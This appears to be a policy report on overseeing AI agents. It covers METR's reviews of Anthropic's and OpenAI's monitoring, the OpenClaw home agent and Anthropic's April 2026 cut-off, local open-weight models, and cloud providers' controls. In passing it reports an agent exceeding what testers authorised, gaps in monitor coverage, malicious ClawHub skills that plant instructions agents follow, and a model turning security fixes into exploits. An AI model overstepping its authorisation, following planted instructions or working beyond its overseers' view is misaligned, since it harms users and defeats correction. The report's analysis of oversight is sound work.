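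Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at the non-profit METR, examined this case in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from the internal version of Anthropic's report, which contained material missing from the public one, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

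Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

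Jurkovic and colleagues could not confirm that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They had only the report, so they also could not compare the monitors' verdicts with the agents' logs. METR had more access on some earlier occasions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR internal documents and written answers and let it interview staff.

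METR had reached a similar verdict in May on a different part of Anthropic's previous report, about the automation of research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low because other tests had shown that the model could not yet do the work. It said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, which included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In both cases the reassurance came largely from what the models could not do, and it will weaken as they improve unless the monitoring improves too.

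Even an accurate monitor is of little use for agents it doesn't cover. The contents list of the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* includes a case in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring. Anthropic also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological risks. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that outside researchers estimated that only about 75 to 94 per cent of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring. If 10,000 agents shared that traffic equally, about 600 to 2,500 of them would not be eligible.

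### What an authority would need

A government body that wanted to do this work itself would need the logs, including each agent's inputs and tool use. It would also need an independent count of the agents so that it could notice missing records. Companies do not always have such a count. Anthropic discovered the transcripts that its first search had missed while assembling material for METR.

The authority would also need a legal right to the logs of both the agents a company sells and those it uses internally. Logs from customers' agents contain private correspondence, unpublished research and business plans. If the authority could read all of this, it would have a powerful surveillance tool, so the law would have to restrict what it could search for and how long it could keep the results.

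Computing power is probably the easiest part of watching thousands of agents. On the rack model, reading all of OpenAI's estimated 2025 output once, as its models produced it, would take about 42 racks, or some 3,000 chips, although long contexts could multiply that several times. Choosing a model to do the reading is harder. The most capable models belong to the companies under supervision, and a weaker open-weight model may be unable to interpret what a stronger agent is doing.

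Government AI institutes mostly test models rather than monitor agents in use. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on cybersecurity tasks and published a report on an incident in which an agent went beyond what the testers had authorized. Such tests give an institute full logs of its own experiments but no view of the agents at work inside a company. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was about to get a new director in April 2026, when the newsletter Transformer published an issue titled *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

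Skilled staff are also scarce outside government. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, yet one employee carried out its March test of Anthropic's internal monitoring, finding several new weaknesses in three weeks. Two people spent three weeks on the equivalent exercise at OpenAI in October, which produced the estimate of monitored traffic.

### Assessors inside the companies

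Anthropic and OpenAI have started to let outside assessors work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it named four embedded organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

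Six people reading full time would cover less than half of what a single agent writes in a day. Their access is still useful because they can choose which logs to examine, question the engineers who run the monitors, and check whether a monitor catches what the company believes it catches.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of deeper access. The evaluators saw extensive non-public data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help competing developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers where redactions had mattered. In a conclusion unwelcome to the company, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found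 it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. The evaluators could judge the evidence much better than they could have from a report, but the public has to take more of their reasoning on trust.

That makes their independence important. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that they have too little of it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify METR from assessing Anthropic, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

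METR's published criticisms are some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic gave up its veto a month after Gyges wrote. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. A bank supervisor works for an agency that can impose penalties and restrict the bank's business. METR can publish a warning about an agent, but Anthropic decides whether to switch the agent off.

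## OpenClaw: an agent on a home computer that thinks in a data centre

Anthropic can also withhold its models from agents that run on other people's computers. In April 2026, its flat-rate subscriptions stopped covering one of these, the open-source agent OpenClaw. Users could still connect OpenClaw to Anthropic's Claude models (VentureBeat, 2026), but they had to pay for every token. Anthropic controlled only the inference for these agents and did not host them, store their files or write their software.

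Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released the program in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. He built it as a side project to see what a language model would do with a lasting memory, tools and access to messaging apps, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). It suddenly became popular in the last week of January 2026. Anthropic complained that the name sounded too much like Claude, so Steinberger changed it to Moltbot and, three days later, to OpenClaw. By 2 March the project had 247,000 stars on GitHub, the site where developers share code. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use.

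Enthusiasts also rushed to buy small computers to run their agents day and night. A modest machine is enough because the heavy computation happens in a data centre.

### What runs at home

Suppose a user on a train sends OpenClaw a WhatsApp message asking it to move a dentist's appointment. The message goes to the gateway, a program that keeps running on the home computer and connects messaging apps to the agent. The gateway adds notes from earlier conversations and descriptions of available skills, then runs the same kind of loop as Codex. When the remote model's output calls for the calendar, the gateway opens it on the home computer.

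ClawDocs' *Architecture Overview* explains that the agent's memory consists of ordinary text files on the user's disk. Its settings and passwords are stored there too. Skills are also text files, each with instructions for a particular kind of job. Anyone can write one, and many people share theirs on a public site called ClawHub.

OpenClaw also acts without a message from the user. According to ClawDocs, by default it wakes every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention, and sends no message if nothing does. Users can also schedule jobs, such as a news summary at nine each morning.

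These wake-ups cost money even when nothing happens. If each one sends the model 20,000 tokens, 48 a day add up to nearly a million tokens. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's April 2026 price of $3 per million input tokens, that costs about $86 a month, more than four times the price of the cheapest Claude subscription. According to ClawDocs, the default interval is longer, at one hour, for users who log in with a Claude account.

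Only OpenClaw's model runs remotely. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han et al., 2026) tested OpenClaw and six similar harnesses on 350 real software problems. With all network access blocked during each task except the connections needed for inference, the harnesses could still read files, edit code and run programs. Outside a test, an agent also depends on the messaging service and any websites it uses. Users can replace the remote model with one on their own machine, but it will be less capable.

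### Counting agents from outside

OpenClaw normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but some owners made their agent's control panel reachable from the whole internet. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports 21,639 of these panels on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Censys searched for page titles containing the program's two earlier names, so it may have missed panels that already showed the new one. Most of the panels required a secret token before a visitor could do anything. At least 30 per cent appeared to be on Alibaba's cloud servers rather than on home computers.

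Later counts were much larger. Cruz gave one for the security firm Bitsight in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, and Constantinescu (2026) reported one by its competitor SecurityScorecard in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. The figure of half a million comes from a live Censys search that Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran during an interview with VentureBeat. A week later, the security blog CyberDesserts ran its own Censys search and published the result in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

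| First source of the count | Date in 2026 | Reachable instances |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | over 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard | February | over 135,000 |
| Etay Maor | 24 March | almost 500,000 |
| CyberDesserts | 31 March | 63,070 |

Maor's result is eight times the one that CyberDesserts got from the same search engine a week later. The two searches probably counted different things, since owners may have closed some panels in that week but are unlikely to have closed seven out of eight. VentureBeat did not publish Maor's query, and a broad query could include old records or pages that only mention OpenClaw. CyberDesserts published its query, which covered four ports and only machines that Censys had scanned since the day before. The CyberDesserts figure is better evidence because anyone with access to Censys can check it.

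CyberDesserts argues that exposure fell by about half after February, as owners responded to security warnings. That may be true, but CyberDesserts compared its own count with SecurityScorecard's, and the two firms' scanning systems could easily produce counts that differ by that much.

A stranger can't necessarily take over every agent they can reach. The security vendor Admin By Request says over 50,000 of the 135,000 instances SecurityScorecard counted were exploitable, while VentureBeat attributes a figure of 15,200 to SecurityScorecard. The smaller number may come from earlier in the count, which Constantinescu notes jumped within a day.

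Techzine describes a flaw that let an attacker take full control of an agent even when OpenClaw accepted connections only from its own computer. If the user clicked a malicious link, the attacker could steal the agent's token. The developers fixed the flaw on 29 January, but most of the instances that researchers found were still running older versions. Each owner has to install the update because nobody can send it to every copy at once.

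None of these counts gives the total number of OpenClaw agents. The Next Web wrote that more than 135,000 instances were "estimated to be running" in April, which matches SecurityScorecard's February count of exposed machines. Scans cannot detect an agent behind a home router with its default settings, so the total could be many times higher. Governments have no register of these agents, and a computer that runs only a harness uses too little electricity to attract attention. The model companies would be the best source for a national count, although each knows only about its own customers.

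Local files offer much less protection from thieves. On 22 February a seller on a criminal forum offered access to a British chief executive's computer for $25,000. The main attraction was the executive's OpenClaw assistant, which held the company's production database, the keys to a trading account and every conversation with the executive, all in unencrypted text files. VentureBeat reports that the company's security team had no central way to shut the agent down or to find out how many others employees were running.

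Skills are another weakness because they can contain instructions from strangers that the agent follows with the user's permissions. The security firm Koi found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub in its first audit and had found 824 by mid-February. A supervising agent such as ClawKeeper's Watcher could catch some of them, but only on the machines of people who choose to install it.

### Restrictions on office computers

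China's government was the first to restrict OpenClaw on a large scale. According to CyberDesserts, Bloomberg reported on 11 March 2026 that the authorities had told state-run companies and government agencies not to install it on office devices. Bank employees had to report any copies they already had so that security staff could review them. The rules also covered personal phones on a company's network.

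The authorities did not try to stop private use. Local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidising companies that built products on OpenClaw, and crowds had gathered outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen for help installing it. At the end of March, about half the instances that CyberDesserts counted were on the servers of three Chinese cloud companies, with roughly 14,000 at Tencent, 12,000 at Alibaba and 5,400 at Baidu. These belong mostly to developers and start-ups, so they are not evidence that state employees ignored the rules.

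Belgium's national cybersecurity centre warned people about OpenClaw's flaws but did not ban the program. Both governments' measures are realistic for software that anyone can copy. An employer can inspect an office laptop and discipline its user, so a rule for offices is enforceable. A ban on OpenClaw in private homes would be very hard to enforce without help from the companies that supply the models.

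### The cut-off of April 2026

Google restricted OpenClaw's users before Anthropic did. In February it cut off people, some of whom paid $250 a month, who were using OpenClaw to draw on Google's coding product, Antigravity. Varun Mohan, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called this "malicious usage" that had degraded the service for others, and said the company had limited capacity, as VentureBeat reports. On 27 February Google restored the accounts but kept the ban on outside tools, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Google advised anyone who wanted to use such tools to pay per token through its API, which lets other software call a model.

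Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, announced the change on 3 April, and it took effect the next day. "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools," he wrote. He said that the company had to manage its capacity and was putting users of its own products and its API first. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* notes that Anthropic had already tightened limits for its own subscribers at busy times, which supports his explanation.

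A more technical reason was that outside harnesses often failed to reuse text that the servers had already processed. The Next Web reports that one OpenClaw agent running all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of inference at API prices, but gives no source. The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues allows a rough check. In it, OpenClaw took 511 seconds per software problem with the Chinese model GLM 5.1. At the speed and token use they measured, an agent running nonstop would finish about 169 problems a day, reading around 415 million tokens and writing 4 million.

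That day's work would cost about $1,300 at Claude Sonnet 4.6's prices, assuming Claude used as many tokens as GLM 5.1 and the servers processed all the input afresh. But in the benchmark they could reuse 92 per cent of the input. If reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, as they do with the newer Sonnet 5.5, the cost falls to about $270. So the lower end of the reported range is plausible for an agent that works without a break and reuses nothing, but most personal agents probably cost far less. Even $270 a day is more than the $200 that Anthropic's heaviest subscribers were paying for a month.

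Steinberger saw a commercial motive, and accused Anthropic of building OpenClaw's popular features into its own closed harness and then moving to "lock out open source". He had joined OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, in February, when OpenClaw moved to an independent foundation with OpenAI's support. He and the investor Dave Morin tried to persuade Anthropic to reconsider, but by their account they delayed the change by only a week. Claude Code, which competes with OpenClaw for some work, was still covered by the subscription.

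Cherny replied that he liked open-source software and had himself submitted changes to help OpenClaw reuse more text. The high rate of reuse in the benchmark suggests that the technical problem was fixable. The public evidence does not show how much each motive mattered, and they support the same decision, since a company short of chips has good reason to keep them for customers who use its own products.

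Subscribers could keep using Claude in OpenClaw by paying API prices or by buying extra usage, which was discounted by up to 30 per cent if they paid in advance. Anthropic also gave them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription. Some users reported that their costs rose 10- to 50-fold.

The terms kept changing over the following six months:

- On 10 April Anthropic suspended Steinberger's own account for "suspicious" activity and restored it within hours, after his post about it had spread widely, as told in *Anthropic temporarily banned OpenClaw's creator from accessing Claude* (2026).
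- By 21 April Anthropic's staff had told the OpenClaw team that users could again connect through Claude's own command-line program, according to ClawdBytes (2026).
- In May Anthropic announced that from 15 June subscribers would get a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200, depending on their plan, for outside tools.
- On 15 June it paused that plan. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* states that outside apps would still draw on the ordinary subscription limits.
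- On 7 October it added monthly API credits to some of its more expensive plans and left the subscription rules as they were.

Anthropic may not have followed the policy for every tool. In Invidious Musings' *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), published in July, a blogger who had connected another harness, Pi, to a Claude subscription complained that Anthropic was still charging for Pi's usage by the token.

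OpenClaw's maintainers now tell users not to rely on any of these terms. Their documentation page *Anthropic* warns that the company can change its billing and limits without a new release of OpenClaw. Anthropic can also choose which models appear in a subscriber's menu, and it rejects requests for newer models from versions of its program that it considers too old.

A company that supplies inference can therefore limit or end the use of its models by agents on machines it doesn't control. In April Anthropic singled out agents by the harness they ran in, regardless of what they were doing. It could restrict a dangerous agent in the same way, but it would first have to recognise the danger from the agent's requests. An expensive agent is much easier to spot because the company already measures how many tokens each customer uses.

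### Changing supplier

Anthropic could withdraw Claude from an OpenClaw agent but could not stop the agent itself. According to ClawDocs, users can switch to another company's model by changing one line in the settings. The agent's memory, skills and passwords stay where they were. It is better to switch models between tasks, because switching during a task loses some of the model's private reasoning about it, which newer Claude models tie to the model that produced it.

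Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced its credit plan in May, many of the replies came from users who said they were moving to Codex, and that OpenAI encouraged switching by offering new business customers two months of free use. Nobody has published figures for how many users left, and angry posts are a poor guide. OpenClaw's development continued, and InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) describes a major new version in September.

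How much a user loses by switching depends heavily on the replacement. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, OpenClaw solved 71 per cent of the software problems with GLM 5.1, at about $1 each, and 61 per cent with Qwen 3.6-flash, a cheaper Chinese model, at about 25 cents each. A user who mainly wants help with a diary might not notice the difference, but a programmer who needs the best available model has only a few suppliers to choose from.

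Those suppliers can impose similar limits. Google restricted OpenClaw six weeks before Anthropic did, and both cited capacity. OpenAI's generous terms in May were temporary, and Axios expects every company to move away from unlimited use eventually. If they all raised prices together, users could switch to the many companies that serve open-weight models, or run a model at home. Because users can switch, a single supplier that cuts off an agent on safety grounds may only send its owner to a less careful supplier.

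### When one company holds every part

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are personal agents for similar errands, but each company provides the model, the harness, the memory and the servers. Each can do three things that OpenClaw's foundation cannot: see all of an agent's work, including the notes it keeps between tasks; pause one agent or all of them; and fix a security flaw for everyone at once.

An authority would find these agents much easier to deal with, because it can send one company a demand for records or an order to switch off a feature without knowing where any user lives. Thieves also get a single, very valuable target, although a large company can probably defend its servers better than most people can defend a home computer.

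The difference matters most to the user when the company closes an account. Steinberger lost access to Claude for a few hours in April, but his agent's files were still on his own disk and he could have connected them to another model. Someone whose hosted agent is suspended may lose the model, the agent's memory and its links to other services all at once. During Google's action in February, some users said they were locked out of their entire Google accounts, including their email. Google DeepMind replied that it had cut off only access to Antigravity.

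## Running the whole agent at home

An OpenClaw user can replace the remote model with one that runs on the same computer as the agent. The agent then needs no account with an AI company, and no provider can watch or suspend it. The owner can still unplug the computer, but an authority would have to find out that the agent exists before it could stop the agent.

How far this weakens outside control depends on how good a model people can run on hardware they can buy and how many agents that hardware supports. Commentators often put open-weight models a few months behind the best closed ones, which is about right for the largest, but those need server hardware. Models that fit on a home computer are smaller and further behind.

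### How far behind

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far the largest open-weight models trail closed ones, using an index of benchmark scores designed for comparisons over time. The method identifies the first day a publicly available closed model scored as well as a given open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

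The gap for Kimi was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, but it will keep growing by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. An average is therefore more informative. Epoch AI used its own index to estimate an average gap of four months for the first part of 2026.

Public benchmarks probably overstate how well open-weight models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones, which developers cannot easily train for.

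Epoch AI's *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025) measures a different lag, between the best models of any size and the best that a person can run on one gaming card, a graphics processor sold for video games. Epoch AI first worked out the largest model that would fit in the memory of Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, which was about 28 billion weights for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for its successor, the RTX 5090. It then compared the best open-weight models below these limits with the best models of any size. On each of four measures, it fitted one line to the small models' top scores over time and another to the top scores of models of any size, and took the average distance between the two lines.

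| Measure | Average lag of the best single-card model |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, questions on many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond, hard science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, votes by users on which answer is better | 12.4 months |

The composite index includes both of the question sets below it, so the three shorter lags are not independent evidence. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, and that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The longer lag on LM Arena, where users ask their own questions, is consistent with that warning. However, small models were catching up there, improving by 125 points a year while frontier models improved by 80.

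The study also assumed a context of only 8,000 tokens, which is short for an agent. By Epoch AI's figures, a context of 20,000 tokens would use 15 gibibytes of the card's memory instead of 6.6. The largest model that fits would then have about 25 billion weights, down from 40 billion.

Newer evidence on single cards is patchier. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecast that one RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM 5.2, a very large open-weight model, in roughly 18 months. Models of that size already trail the closed frontier by about four months, so on this schedule the best model on one card would be nearly two years behind. Osman was making an optimistic case for home hardware, which suggests that 6 to 12 months is too short an estimate of the lag for the work that the largest models do best.

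### One gaming card

The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is still too expensive to run at home. It has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 44 cards. At the 2025 price of just under $2,500 a card, that is about $110,000, not counting the machines to hold them. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, a Chinese news report on the release, also points out that being able to download this model is far from being able to run it.

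A model with 27 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes 13.5 gigabytes and fits on one graphics card. Real files are a little larger. The compressed weights of Qwen 3.8 27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, come to about 17 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*.

To write one token, the card must fetch all of these weights from its memory. Tom's Hardware gives the card's memory bandwidth as 1.8 terabytes a second, so the limit for a single agent is

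1,800 gigabytes per second ÷ 17 gigabytes per token ≈ 106 tokens per second.

No card uses all of its rated bandwidth, so the real speed will be below the limit unless the software drafts several tokens at a time. Even at half the limit, one agent would run well above the 35 tokens a second that users tend to accept.

Several agents can share each fetch of the weights, as they do in a rack, but the card soon runs out of memory for their contexts. The weights and about 2 gigabytes for other software leave 13 gigabytes free. On Epoch AI's 2025 assumptions, that is enough for one agent with a context of 8,000 tokens. Newer models can store their intermediate results in much less memory. If a 27-billion-weight model needed as little memory per token as Kimi K2.6, the card could hold about 14 agents with 25,000 tokens each. Each agent could write at 35 tokens a second if the card reached a little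 under 60 per cent of its rated bandwidth and did not have to reprocess old text at every step.

A gaming card can serve between one agent and about a dozen, while a rack could serve about 3,600 agents with contexts of that length. At short contexts, the rack's 72 chips produce roughly 400,000 tokens a second, nearly 3,800 times what the card produces for a single agent. The rack's chips have faster memory, but most of the difference comes from sharing each memory fetch among hundreds of requests.

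Cheaper machines are slower. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) reports tests of small desktop computers running the same Qwen model. The fastest for one user, a $4,000 Corsair, generated 19.8 tokens a second. The fastest with eight simultaneous requests, an ASUS, generated 40 tokens a second in total, or five per request. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, OpenClaw generated about 24,000 tokens per software problem and finished in eight and a half minutes with a hosted model. The Corsair would need about 20 minutes just to generate that many tokens, which is fine for an overnight job but tedious for someone waiting for the result.

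### Bigger models on slower memory

Epoch AI counted only models that fit entirely on the card. An owner can also keep most of the weights in the computer's main memory, which is cheaper and slower. This works best with mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so the computer has much less to fetch.

The start-up Axel Labs took this approach quite far in December. Its *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (2026) describes running a model with 748 billion weights on one older gaming card, a server processor and 468 gibibytes of main memory. The model wrote 79 tokens a second in a filmed test and averaged 43 a second on a set of 18 shorter prompts. The company made both measurements itself and has a product to promote, but it published the prompt, the timings and the model's answer for the filmed test.

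Reading was much slower than writing. The machine took 197 seconds to produce its first word when given a log of 128,000 tokens, so it read about 650 tokens per second. An agent that opened several long files would spend much of its time reading them, even if it stored the results for later steps. The machine also had far more memory than an ordinary desktop. A small firm or a determined hobbyist can afford it, and for them the lag is shorter than the single-card study implies.

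At its extreme, the same idea lets almost any computer run almost any model. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes software that runs a 1.5-terabyte model, though slowly, with only 25 gigabytes of main memory by keeping the rest of the model on disk. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion weights per token, or 52 gigabytes at half a byte each. A fast home drive reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so if every weight came from the drive, one token would take over 7 seconds and a 1,000-token answer about two hours. A person with one important question might wait that long, but an agent that needs hundreds of steps would take weeks.

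### Two years of progress on a laptop

Home computers can now run much better models than they could in 2024, and little of the improvement came from better hardware. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tracks the best open-weight model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro. Each model had to fit in 128 gigabytes of memory after compression and generate at least five tokens a second. The article compares the models using scores from a single version of the Artificial Analysis index.

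| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but a score of 40 on the index does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 20. The dip in March 2025 is also an error by the article's own rule, since the laptop's owner could still have run Qwen 2.5. Neither problem affects the main finding. The laptop's maximum memory stayed the same throughout, although its bandwidth rose by about half.

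Part of the improvement came from mixture-of-experts models. The laptop generated 8 to 12 tokens a second with a conventional model of 70 billion weights, and 40 to 60 with gpt-oss-120B, which has more weights but uses only 5 billion of them per token. Stronger compression also helped, reducing the 284 billion weights of DeepSeek V4 Flash to 81 gigabytes. Developers also became much better at training small models to reason. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46, one point below the winner, and at 15 gigabytes it fits on a gaming graphics card.

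These scores are for the uncompressed models on servers. The article estimates that ordinary compression lowers them by one to three points, and that the more severe kind used for DeepSeek V4 Flash lowers them slightly more. Long contexts are a bigger problem for agents, because text generation slows by 30 to 50 per cent on recent MacBooks beyond about 10,000 tokens.

Apple computers are no longer the only ones with enough memory to run a whole agent at home. *Thin, Light and Built for Everything* (Rastogi, 2026) lists six manufacturers selling Windows laptops with Nvidia chips and up to 128 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia also plans a setting that divides the graphics processor between the program on screen and agents working in the background.

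### Do local models defeat control through compute?

One view is that agents run at home already escape hardware controls and oversight, or soon will. A government can restrict who buys the newest data-centre chips, but within a year or two, gaming cards that people already own can run models of similar ability. By then nobody can recall the weights, no provider has logs, and one card uses less electricity than a hairdryer. The laptop figures strengthen this argument because most of the gain came from better models, so a freeze on sales of new hardware in 2024 would have done little to prevent it.

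The opposite view is that home hardware gives people a few agents that are some months out of date, while companies with data centres have millions of newer ones. Matching OpenAI's estimated output in 2025 would take about two million RTX 5090s if each ran one agent. A single card would take 39 years to generate the 130 billion tokens of the Navier–Stokes run, and its weaker model would probably not find the proof. Running 10,000 agents would take over 700 cards, even at 14 agents per card. At their rated power, those cards would draw about 400 kilowatts, enough for an electricity company to notice the buyer.

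An attacker might avoid that by hijacking other people's computers and running one agent on each. This is harder than hijacking computers to send spam, because few home computers have a suitable graphics card, and the owners of those that do may notice their games running slowly. It gets easier as good models get smaller.

Both views are right about the hardware and differ mainly on which dangers matter. Some harms require many agents. A company that wants to automate its own AI research, replace thousands of workers or attack a whole country's computer systems at once needs a large and steady supply of tokens. Controls on chips and on the companies that rent them out still limit these uses.

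Other harms need only one capable agent with enough time. It might break into a particular firm's network, empty somebody's bank account or help one person make a biological weapon. Open-weight models' lag of several months behind closed ones protects people from these harms only if they use the time to prepare. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an experiment from October 2026 in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but the browser's users had not yet received. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each, even though its hacking ability was generally six to seven months behind that of the best closed models.

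GLM 5.3 is probably still too large for a gaming card, since Osman expected it would take another 18 months before even its predecessor could run on one. Most people who want to misuse it today would have to rent servers, which gives a compute provider some chance to notice. Providers lose that chance once people can run a model of the same ability at home.

The boundary between the two kinds of harm also depends on how many tokens the agent needs for each victim. At 106 tokens a second, a card generates about 9 million tokens a day, enough for 30,000 fraudulent emails of 300 tokens. Mass email fraud therefore doesn't need a data centre, at least until victims reply and the agent has to keep up thousands of conversations.

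Against harms that one agent can cause, then, control through chips buys time and little else.

### What remains when nobody hosts the agent

Once a developer releases a model's weights, no single company can affect every copy. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, before publishing it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the company cut hacking data.

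Leaving data out of a model's training is probably harder to undo than training the model to refuse requests, because a user who wants the ability back must supply the missing knowledge. But anyone with the weights and enough chips can try. Hacking also draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot AI wanted the model to keep. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model solved 65.7 per cent of a set of programming tasks, compared with 58.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. A more cautious new release also doesn't affect older models that people have already downloaded.

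A government could forbid developers to release the weights of dangerous models. The United States debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026). Mozilla, which has long advocated open software, gives examples of projects that a ban might harm. Farmers in East Africa use a small model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants without a signal, and a broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. A broad ban would affect such projects, while a narrow one would have to define which abilities are too dangerous. Neither would bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba unless China adopted it too.

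The services that an agent calls can still refuse its requests, wherever its model runs. A bank can delay a suspicious payment, and an email provider can block an account that sends 30,000 messages a day. Neither needs to know whether a person or an agent is responsible. Software companies can also shorten the time between publishing a security fix and delivering it to users, which would have left less time for attacks like those on Firefox.

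These defences don't work against an agent that only gives its owner advice. If someone asks a local model how to grow a pathogen, no message leaves the house. Others can intervene only when the person orders materials or equipment, or when somebody who knows them becomes worried and calls the police.

Fraud, hacking and making biological weapons are crimes whatever tools the offender uses. Once the police have a suspect, they can seize a home computer, and an agent that keeps its memory in ordinary text files may have left a detailed record of what it did. If the agent was hosted, investigators can use the company's logs to find the customer. If it ran locally, they have to start from the victim, because the offender has the only logs and a strong reason to delete them.

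## What cloud companies can see and refuse

The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill the memory of 44 gaming graphics cards, so most people who want to run the model themselves have to rent servers. The provider that owns those servers knows who pays for them and can switch them off. Researchers have proposed that governments require providers to check their customers and keep records, as banks must do to combat money laundering.

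In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require identity checks on customers who buy enough computing power to develop advanced AI. Microsoft supported similar checks that year. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for providers. They would act as securers, protecting customers' models from theft; as record keepers, noting who used how much computing power; as verifiers, checking that customers are who they claim to be and are running the kind of job they declared; and as enforcers, slowing or cutting off customers who break the rules.

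For business reasons, cloud companies already collect customers' names, payment details, internet addresses and hours of use, and they can refuse a customer or close an account at once. Their security is probably good enough against opportunistic thieves but not against hackers who work for a state. They are weakest at verification, because they can't tell which model a customer is running without looking at the customer's code or data, which their terms of service normally rule out. They therefore can't yet refuse to run a particular model.

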